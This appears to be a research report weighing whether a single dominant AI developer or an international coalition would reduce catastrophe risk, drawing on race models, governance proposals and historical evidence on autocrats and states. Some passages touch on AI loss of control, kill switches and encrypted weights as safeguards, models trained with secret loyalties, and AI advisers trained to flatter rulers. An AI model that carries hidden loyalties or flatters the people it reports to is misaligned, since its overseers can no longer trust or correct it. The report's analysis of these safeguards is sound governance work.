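People who agree completely about what a merger would do could still disagree about whether to have one.

Forethought is more confident that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement is bigger than the difference between one project and several. A good single project might only train and test the basic models, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Several projects might need a central body's approval before trying to train a much more capable model. A merger isn't inevitable. For instance, if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money.

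### A project that several governments share

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought asks who should run the first project to build artificial general intelligence if that project might turn into a world government. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country, because the other members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. The coalition would be temporary, with a fixed date for renegotiating it, since people might design a much better arrangement once they had advanced AI to help them.

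The note favors a coalition of democracies over a worldwide democracy partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept the latter. It also argues that going from one ruler to an electorate of 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only ten or so. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

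The head count equates having a vote with having control. If 100 million people elect a president who alone commands the AI, one person is still in charge. Most of humanity would also live under a world government it had no part in choosing. Forethought wants to offer countries outside the coalition large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, but a dominant coalition would be difficult to hold to its promises.

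The model for such a coalition is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built the network alone, but chose to share it to win friends during the Cold War. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 percent from other members. Intelsat reached every continent by 1969. New rules in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

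MacAskill turns this history into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The plan is meant to create a dominant actor that can slow down at dangerous moments, without letting any one country control it.

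The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. A major decision, such as which goals to train into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares but would have no vote. If they bought all 23 percent, and the count left out non-voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. It could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and the only check left would be the need for six founders to agree.

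MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use a complete copy unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards are a much stronger check than a promise, but they might have to stop a country that already had superintelligent AI to help it get around them. The 2025 study leaves open whether members could enforce their agreement in that case.

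The history of Intelsat only modestly supports the plan. Everyone expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, which made it easier for America to promise its partners more power later. Regional satellite networks and fibre-optic cables eventually broke Intelsat's near-monopoly. A country with a growing lead in AI would have less reason to make such a promise, and a competitor might never arrive to weaken its position.

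America's allies have more to bargain with this time. The Netherlands makes machines that the United States currently needs to obtain advanced chips, and allied countries could threaten to withhold those machines. They would lose this leverage once America had enough chips or could make its own, so they would have to win their safeguards early. MacAskill supports the plan only tentatively. He worries that a shared project would be slow and bureaucratic and could still concentrate too much power.

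### Restraining a company that pulls ahead

A company might become dominant before any governments agree on a shared project. Cotra thinks this could happen quickly once AI speeds up AI research, and suggests two requirements for AI companies. They would have to offer for sale any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to train in a secret loyalty. An independent third party would have to verify that they do both.

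Requiring a company to sell every model it uses would stop it from keeping the strongest AI to itself, and customers could use that AI to defend themselves against the company. However, if a model was too dangerous to sell, the company would have to stop using it too, which might be the right result, or regulators would have to allow an exception that a power-hungry company could exploit. Forethought suggests a weaker rule that would require the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. This would limit its lead without making it share its newest work.

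Training AI to obey the law would protect people better against a company than against a government that could change the law. A commenter on Cotra's post, Linch, thinks it much more likely that the government will partly or fully nationalise AI companies and decide what their models should value. In that case the danger would come from the president rather than the chief executive, and Cotra's second remedy would help only if courts and legislators could still restrain the president.

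Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level, which would be the most direct way to prevent dominance. She concedes that this conflicts with preventing an AI takeover, because companies in a tighter race have less time for alignment and control. Keeping them precisely level would also be hard. Her two remedies are meant to limit what a leader can do with its lead, so that a careful company could stay ahead without everyone having to trust it.

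### One multiplier for very different worlds

If the hazard depends this much on who dominates and under what checks, a single hazard multiplier for "dominance" averages very different cases. Suppose a well-restrained coalition would halve the hazard, while a chief executive whom nobody could restrain would quadruple it. If each is equally likely to dominate, the average multiplier is 2.25, which is wrong for both.

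Using the average multiplier can also give the wrong probability. If the cumulative hazard without dominance is 0.2, the chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent. It falls to about 10 percent under the coalition and rises to 55 percent under the chief executive, and the average of those two probabilities is 32 percent. The average multiplier gives 36 percent. More seriously, a government relying on either figure would conclude that it should prevent dominance of any kind, even though in this example the coalition is safer than having no dominant actor.

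## What models of AI races find about the number of developers

Supporters and critics of dominance disagree about whether a developer without rivals would build AI more safely. Researchers can't rerun the development of AI with fewer companies, so they have built mathematical models of AI races in which they can change only the number of developers. More developers usually mean more danger in these models. But danger also increases with the size of the prize for winning, which is very large if the winner could dominate the world.

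### An early race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

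A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ. The winner depends mainly on the teams' ability when μ is large, and on how much they neglect safety when it is small.

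Suppose the n teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds danger in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table shows the results when μ and e are both 1, for this case and for the case where every team knows every other team's ability.

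| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | Chance of disaster if everybody knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

When abilities are public, the leader can choose more safety the further ahead it is, as in the argument that a secure leader has time to be careful. If the leader's safety is s and its lead in ability is Δ, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so its AI would succeed with a probability of less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. It stops trying to overtake once s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which happens when s is at most Δ/e. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes an 80 percent risk of disaster, and one that is a full point ahead takes none.

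Adding teams can make this race less dangerous. If each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is more likely to include a strong team. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. With μ at 1 instead, the same change raises it from 56 to 72 percent.

### How labs decide when to slow down

The teams in that model choose a level of safety once, and then the race is over. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows AI labs month by month through a "takeoff period" that starts with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The catastrophe is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. At each moment the hazard rate, λ, is:

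λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. The state hazard at capability F is h(F). The step hazard is k(F) × dF/dt, where k(F) is the danger of each unit of new capability and dF/dt is the speed at which capability grows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and both hazards shrink as S grows. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent.

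A lab that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spends more months there. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. When three labs race at full speed, V is about 0.083. In the main version of the model, V falls as labs slow down, and they keep slowing until V is no greater than what they lose from a month of delay.

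If a common rule sets the same pace for every lab, one of them will win the commercial prize whatever the pace, so hurrying doesn't help the group win it. A month of delay only postpones the labs' profits. The cost of waiting is the discount rate, r, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month, or about 3 percent a year. The best common pace is the one at which V = r.

A lab that decides for itself has more reason to hurry. If there are N labs, each lab's research causes one Nth of the total hazard, so slowing down alone for a month gains it only V/N. It still pays the full cost of waiting, r, and it also becomes less likely to win the prize. That loss depends on two more quantities:

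- κ, the contest sensitivity, measures how much arriving early matters. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

For evenly matched labs, a month's delay costs κ(N − 1)π/N in lost chances of the prize. The lab stops slowing down when V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

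With three labs, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals is 2.5 times as likely to win as either of them. Its chance of winning is 55 percent, compared with 33 percent if all three were level. The right-hand side of the equation is 8.25 percent, of which 0.75 percent comes from waiting and 7.5 percent from the contest. Racing labs therefore refuse any delay that would lower the cumulative hazard by less than 8.25 percentage points a month, a threshold 33 times as high as the common rule's.

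### Two labs, three labs or more

Gan's main results are in the first four columns below. The last column converts each probability into a cumulative hazard.

| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 0.06 |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% | 0.76 |
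| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 1.39 |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% | 1.68 |

The AI Futures Project assumed the 75 percent for three labs and the 18 months, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model adds an estimate of how the risk changes with the number of labs. A fifth lab makes no difference because four labs already spend all their computing power on capability research, except the 5 percent that the model reserves for safety.

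Gan also runs a lower-risk case in which three racing labs have a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule reduces that chance to 3.8 percent.

In these results, each new lab brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and each firm splits its share between speed and safety. Adding firms still makes the race more dangerous, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. Getting a similar result from a different setup makes the finding somewhat more credible, though both models assume that being first is very valuable.

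The two models differ on resources. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always speeds up development, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, more resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has enough to pursue both safety and progress. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This favours a small, well-funded industry, but not necessarily a single firm that nobody can check.

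### From several developers to one

If N is 1 in Gan's equation, the contest term disappears and the condition becomes V = r, so a lone developer would choose the same pace as the common rule. This is an inference, because the game is defined for two or more labs. It is reasonable because a developer with no rivals bears all the hazard its research causes and has nobody to beat.

| | Main case | Lower-risk case |
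|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe with three racing labs | 75% | 25% |
| Probability with one developer | 6% | 3.8% |
| Cumulative hazard with one developer, divided by that with three | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Length of takeoff with one developer | 69 months | 48 months |
| Average monthly hazard with one developer, divided by that with three | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the main case, the cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 with three labs to 0.06 with one developer, a ratio of about 0.04. The ratio of average monthly hazards is smaller because the takeoff lasts 69 months with one developer and 18 with three labs. The monthly average falls from about 0.077 to less than 0.001. The 48 months in the lower-risk case come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the slower pace.

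Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, so that one lab is only a third as dangerous as three at the same speed. A lone lab is then somewhat less careful, because its research does less harm. But its cumulative hazard is about 0.04, or 3% of that of three labs.

These tiny ratios depend on a remarkably patient developer. It would spend 0.06 percent of its computing power on capability research and take almost six years over a job it could finish in 18 months. Its only reason to hurry is a discount rate of 3 percent a year. A real developer might have investors who want a quick return, or a chief executive who hopes to cure diseases soon. The relationship between speed and danger in Gan's model gives the risk for less patient lone developers:

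| Developer's discount rate per month | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard compared with three racing labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 69 months | 6% | 0.04 |
| 0.75% | 55 months | 12% | 0.09 |
| 2.75% | 37 months | 33% | 0.29 |
| 5% | 28 months | 53% | 0.54 |
| 8.25% | 18 months | 75% | 1 |

A lone developer would have to discount the future by more than 8 percent a month to race as fast as three competing labs, which is far more than any ordinary investor would demand. But at 2.75 percent a month, a rate a very impatient investor might have, the lone developer's speed relative to the three labs' is already seven times as high as in the most patient case.

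A foreign competitor could have a similar effect. Gan finds that if a common rule can delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent. If competition with China forced a lone American developer to finish within the same time, the probability would be the same, and the ratio would be about 0.46. Such a developer might not be dominant by this report's definition.

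The benefit of going slowly also depends on safety research. If the research produced no knowledge, extra months would only add exposure to danger, V would be negative, and neither a lone developer nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The length of takeoff matters much less. Holding κ fixed, Gan finds that if a full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months, the risk is 77 percent with racing labs and 10 percent under a common rule. If it lasts 36 months, the risks are 66 and 4 percent.

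Besides dominance, a common rule leads to V = r, with all the labs still in business. In the model, complete openness does too. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move everyone forward. Each would then weigh the whole hazard against its own impatience, as a lone developer does. Real openness would be incomplete, because labs would keep some findings private and publish others late. The model also leaves out the help that openness could give to foreign rivals and people who want to misuse AI.

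Requiring competing labs to do more safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe less than a common rule on their speed does. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety research rises from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs respond by racing harder, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same amount of safety research, a common rule on speed lowers the risk to 4 percent.

### A bigger prize for winning

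The case for dominance looks weaker once the labs know that the winner will dominate. In Gan's model with three labs, doubling κ, which makes arriving first matter more, raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent, while halving it lowers the probability to 49 percent. Raising the prize, π, from 0.5 to 0.75 also increases the probability to 81 percent, and lowering it to 0.25 reduces the probability to 49 percent.

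The increase to 81 percent looks modest only because the labs reach the limit of 95 percent of their computing power. Halving the importance of arriving first still cuts the cumulative hazard by about half with the same number of developers.

The prospect of dominance could raise both quantities. A winner that can permanently shut out its rivals gains more than one with a temporary market lead, and coming second is worth much less. Enmity between teams in the 2013 model could also increase, since losing to a permanent ruler might seem as bad as a disaster. For three teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, with μ at 1, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 doubles the chance of disaster from 33 to 67 percent.

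This danger arises before any developer dominates. Three quarters of the hazard in Gan's full-speed takeoff falls in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only the last three months. If one lab became dominant at the halfway point and removed all later danger, the race would still have carried a 29 percent risk of catastrophe. If the winner became dominant only at the end, its dominance would not reduce the takeoff risk at all. The low figures for a lone developer therefore apply only if one developer is dominant before the dangerous part of the race, and if establishing that dominance does not start an equally dangerous race.

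*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* supports the point that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In its model, states trade safety for performance while they develop a dangerous military technology. A race is more decisive if the same small lead in performance gives a larger chance of victory. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case, because the team with the highest score always wins, however small the difference. If luck also plays a part, cutting corners on safety does less to raise a team's chance of winning.

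States that learn they are far apart in the race compete less, but states that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners. A clear leader might therefore make a race safer, as long as the follower accepts that it has lost. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a follower won't use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. A capable and very hostile follower is more worrying, and fear of permanent domination could make a moderately hostile rival very hostile.

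A large enough prize can make developers race even when they expect a net loss from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". A catastrophe harms everybody, whoever causes it, but nearly all the benefits go to the winner, so a developer that waits still faces much of the danger and gives up the prize. In this model, a more destructive catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy at an expected loss, rather than deterring the race.

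Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same behaviour once the number of firms passes a critical level. Dziuda explains that a firm outside the race would suffer from the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A company's decision to keep racing is therefore not evidence that it thinks the race is worth the risk.

*Strategic Preemption* proposes sharing the prize, for example through a clause obliging the winner to give up part of its windfall. With enough sharing, the suicide region disappears. Sharing reduces the danger by making victory less valuable, whereas the prospect of one company or country ruling the world makes it more valuable.

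### When rivals hold back

Competitors can sometimes slow down without a leader or a government to make them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their pace of development at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

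When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can settle into what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, in which the firm that is behind keeps racing while the leader goes a chosen distance past the safety threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate hazard, both patterns are stable, so the outcome depends partly on what each firm expects the other to do.

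Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race and by 10 percent if both go only as fast as safety work allows. If racing carried a constant hazard of catastrophe, both firms would do better by going slower together once that hazard was above 10 percent a year. Either might still be tempted to race alone, so a shared interest in safety doesn't guarantee that they will hold back.

Greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but widens the suicide region in *Strategic Preemption*. The most likely reason is that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits continuously and can respond to each other's moves, so they always have future profits to protect. In a race for a nearly winner-takes-all prize, the loser has few future profits to protect. If victory brought permanent dominance, the real race would be closer to the winner-takes-all case.

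Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices. That is a problem when AI companies have models far stronger than the ones they sell. Evaluators who could see those models would help rivals hold back even when no firm is dominant, though they might also reveal that the race was very close.

Experimental evidence about how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a two-player race. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum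 of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high just after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, which fits the argument about slack. But the effect of position was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another, and it did not hold for players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves.

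The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the effects they had predicted did not appear. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Every game had two players, and the risk fell only on the player who took it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a lead encourages caution, and no evidence about what a lone developer would do.

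### One company slowing down alone

Models differ on whether one company can slow its rivals by slowing down itself. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower causes its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the prize. In a nearly even race between three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less than that. In the main case, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small act of restraint by one lab doesn't change how fast the others go.

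Greater restraint by one lab does reduce the risk. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point drop is about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

In one real case, Anthropic delayed pretraining a model for six weeks, from November 2026 to January. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

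The AI Futures Project's model gives a figure of 2 to 3 days, which suggests a much smaller effect on the technology. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay's effects, assuming it had come during takeoff and nobody else had responded. If a lab reached the end of takeoff six weeks late, its chance of winning a three-way contest would fall from 33 to 31 percent, and the risk of catastrophe would fall by about one percentage point. If it were only 2 or 3 days late, its chance of winning would barely change, and the risk would fall by less than a tenth of a point. These estimates count only the change in speed. Better security and alignment could reduce the risk by more, but nobody has published an estimate of that benefit.

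Slowing the use of AI in research would have a larger effect. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

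None of this shows that a dominant company would be as careful as the lone developer in the models. Anthropic chose its delay while it had competitors, and kept it short enough to keep competing with them. Amodei thinks a leading company has more power to get others to adopt good practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

### Power, outsiders and overconfidence

Gan leaves out power seizure and assumes the danger ends when takeoff ends. A lone developer that kept control of its AI could still use it to seize power, during takeoff or years later. If rivals added no such risk, a lone developer would remain safer overall in the main case unless its chance of a permanent power seizure was above about 73 percent. In the lower-risk case, the threshold is only 22 percent. People who think misalignment is unlikely should therefore give power seizure much more weight when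 judging whether a lone developer is safer.

The models also leave out most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe. The labs in Gan's model care about their own future profits, and the common rule maximises their combined profits. A lone developer would stop slowing down once further delay no longer raised its profits, even if the rest of humanity wanted it to wait. Outsiders also have reasons to want faster progress, such as better medicine. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses beyond their own into account.

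These models also assume that a lone developer knows how dangerous its work is. If it believed that full-speed development carried a 10 percent risk when the true figure was 75 percent, it would underestimate the cumulative hazard by a factor of about 13 and go much too fast. On Gan's figures, the true probability of catastrophe would then be a little under 40 percent instead of 6 percent. Three labs that made the same mistake would reach the 81 percent limit, so the lone developer would still be safer, but its cumulative hazard would be about 0.3 times theirs instead of 0.04 times.

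This comparison assumes that the rivals are just as wrong. If competitors caught the mistake and persuaded everyone to slow down, several labs could be safer than one. But if the other labs sped up to match the most optimistic one, the mistake would do more damage than it would with a single lab. None of these models includes developers that learn from one another's errors, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

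## What history shows about concentrated power

The race models stop when somebody wins. The main evidence on how a winner with unchecked power would behave, and how long its rule would last, is the history of rulers, states and great powers. None of them dominated the whole world, but some faced far fewer checks than others, which allows a rough comparison.

### What happens when a ruler dies

It is hard to measure how much leaders matter, because countries often change leaders when things are already going badly. A recovery under the new leader might have happened anyway. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of those deaths doesn't depend on the state of the economy. They left out assassinations, which may have political or economic causes.

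Jones and Olken's data covered 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and included 57 usable deaths of leaders. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after. The variance of these changes was 31 percent higher than at other times in the same countries. If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more around a death than at other times. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six leaders) adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth.

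The figure was 2.1 points among autocrats, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effects were especially strong for autocrats who ruled without political parties. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who set up a one-party communist state, and grew by 2.4 percent a year after his death.

These results are evidence that outcomes vary more when a ruler faces few checks, and only weak evidence that outcomes are worse on average. Growth rose by 0.4 points after the average autocrat's death and fell by 0.5 points after the average democrat's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some autocrats were much worse for growth than their successors, and others were much better.

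A wider spread in the quality of rulers matters for catastrophe even if the average stays the same, because no later ruler can make up for an extinction. As a made-up example, suppose the quality of rulers follows a bell curve, and only those at least three standard deviations worse than average cause a catastrophe, but they always do. About one ruler in 740 is that bad. If weaker checks make the curve 50 percent wider, the same threshold is only two standard deviations below average, and about one ruler in 44 is that bad. Over ten rulers, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 1.3 to 21 percent.

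How much the risk grows depends heavily on the threshold. In the example, the wider curve makes a catastrophic ruler 17 times as likely. If the threshold had been two standard deviations on the original curve, the same widening would have made one only four times as likely.

Economic growth is also a very different outcome from catastrophe. Jones and Olken looked for unusual changes in wars after leaders' deaths and found none, though their sample may be too small to detect an effect on something as rare as war.

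Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to measure each leader's contribution to growth. They found that few leaders had a statistically significant effect, and that it is difficult to know which leaders are good for growth. This weakens the argument that dominance is safe in the right hands. If economists can't reliably identify good leaders afterwards, with years of data, choosing one in advance will be even harder.

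### Governments that kill their own people

The worst unchecked governments have killed tens of millions of people. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gives estimates of 65 million deaths under Mao, 25 million civilians killed by the Nazis and 20 million by the Soviets.

All three totals are uncertain. Scholars could investigate most Nazi crimes from 1945 but could not document the Soviet ones until the 1990s, and Caplan thinks the Soviet total was probably higher. The totals also depend on what counts as killing. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine in which about 30 million people died, and counting only executions and deaths in camps would give a much lower figure for China.

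To estimate how often unchecked power leads to mass killing, a researcher would have to count the many unchecked governments that killed few people, not just three notorious regimes. Caplan distinguishes totalitarian governments, which try to remake human nature, from merely authoritarian ones, which he thinks are arguably still the most common form of government.

The Soviet case suggests that the ruler matters as well as the system. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state, but he killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. With so few checks on the ruler, the number of deaths depended heavily on one man's choices, much as economic growth did in the autocracies Jones and Olken studied.

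Unchecked rulers can also blunder into disasters they wanted to avoid. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan blames such mistakes partly on one person's quirks deciding the fate of millions and partly on subordinates' fear that reporting bad news will make them look disloyal. An AI adviser would not fear arrest, but developers could still train it to tell the ruler what he wanted to hear.

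On the other hand, Stalin's government developed nuclear weapons very quickly once he made them a priority. Caplan concludes that totalitarian governments are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. A dominant actor of this kind might respond well to an approaching asteroid but fail to deal with a flaw in its own AI because people were afraid to report it.

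None of these governments came close to causing extinction. The Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of their own people than any other totalitarian regime, but three-quarters of Cambodians were still alive after three years. Mass killing on this scale is horrific, but it counts as one of the three catastrophes only if the regime is permanent or goes on to cause something worse.

### Wars in a world with one great power

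Since the end of the Cold War, the United States has had a large military lead over every other country. The political scientist Wohlforth argued in 1999 that such a world is peaceful, because no rival can hope to win and the leader has reason to keep order. His argument resembles hegemonic stability theory, which holds that the international system is most stable when one state leads it.

Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), disagreed. He counted the years great powers had spent at war since 1816. The last column below instead gives wars per decade, calculated from his data.

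| Period | Great powers | Share of great powers' years spent at war | Wars per decade involving a great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% | 2.5 |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% | 0.7 |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 1.8 |

The 59 percent figure depends on how Monteiro counts. After 1989 the United States was the only great power, so whenever it was at war, the share of great powers at war was 100 percent. Between 1816 and 1945 there were about six great powers at a time, and those at peace lowered the share. Counted per decade, wars involving a great power were less common with one great power than with several, though more common than with two.

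Monteiro's explanation doesn't depend on the statistics. During the Cold War, a small state threatened by one superpower could often get help from the other, but a small state that quarrels with the only great power has nobody to turn to. It also can't be sure what the great power intends, so it may build up its weapons, which gives the great power a reason to attack. If the great power withdraws from world affairs instead, middle-sized powers may fight each other.

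Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, replied that Monteiro's measure was a convoluted way of counting Iraq and Afghanistan. By most other measures, such as the number of people killed or an individual's risk of dying in organised violence, he considers the period the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about the causes, so the peace might owe little to American dominance.

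Both men agree that a world with one great power can't have a war between great powers. This matters more than the points they dispute, because a war between great powers is the kind most likely to end in extinction. Removing that danger would push the hazard multiplier below 1. But 22 years is a very short period to judge from. Even if the chance of such a war were 2 percent a year, there would be a 64 percent chance of getting through those years without one.

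The American case is also a poor guide to complete dominance, because Russia, China and several other countries can deter the United States with nuclear weapons. Monteiro says his theory would no longer apply if the leading state could control how all other states behaved abroad. His warning is most relevant to a country with a large lead in AI whose weaker rivals can still resist.

### How long states last

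In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used survival analysis to study how long premodern states lasted. Their main data covered 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off.

A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to the University of Exeter, so few people live past 100. Some states have lasted for millennia because their risk of ending eventually stops rising.

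Not all studies have found the same curve. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), Scheffer and colleagues got a similar result from a second database, but an earlier study of 42 empires found that the risk didn't change with age. *Cliophysics*, a study of African governments, found that in some countries the risk was high at first, then fell, and then rose again.

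CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the main database, warns that many of the dates are uncertain. The database also doesn't separate disastrous collapses from a loss of independence or a change in the ruling elite, so a state could be recorded as ending without much changing for the people who lived there.

In this research, "hazard" means the chance that a state ends in a given year, even though its end may be good for people living under a tyranny. A dominant actor's rule can be permanent only if this hazard falls almost to zero. At a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year, roughly what an average lifespan of 200 years implies, a state would have a 0.7 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a hazard about 7,000 times lower.

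*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* modelled farming societies in which states could invade each other or collapse from within. In the simulation, the largest empires had few rivals strong enough to invade them, but all eventually collapsed because the elite outgrew the positions available to it. The model assumes that every farming state is prone to this kind of collapse. AI officials with no ambitions or children would remove this particular cause of collapse.

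Scheffer and colleagues left out states after 1800, partly because many still exist and partly because modern states work differently, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). A government that ran on AI would differ much more from those earlier states. Past rulers grew old, depended on human helpers whom AI could replace, and nearly always had rivals beyond their borders.

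### Why a world government might not fall

Caplan considers what would happen if a totalitarian regime had no rivals. The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and he asks whether this was inevitable or just lucky. He admits that his evidence is thin, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that he counts it as a single observation.

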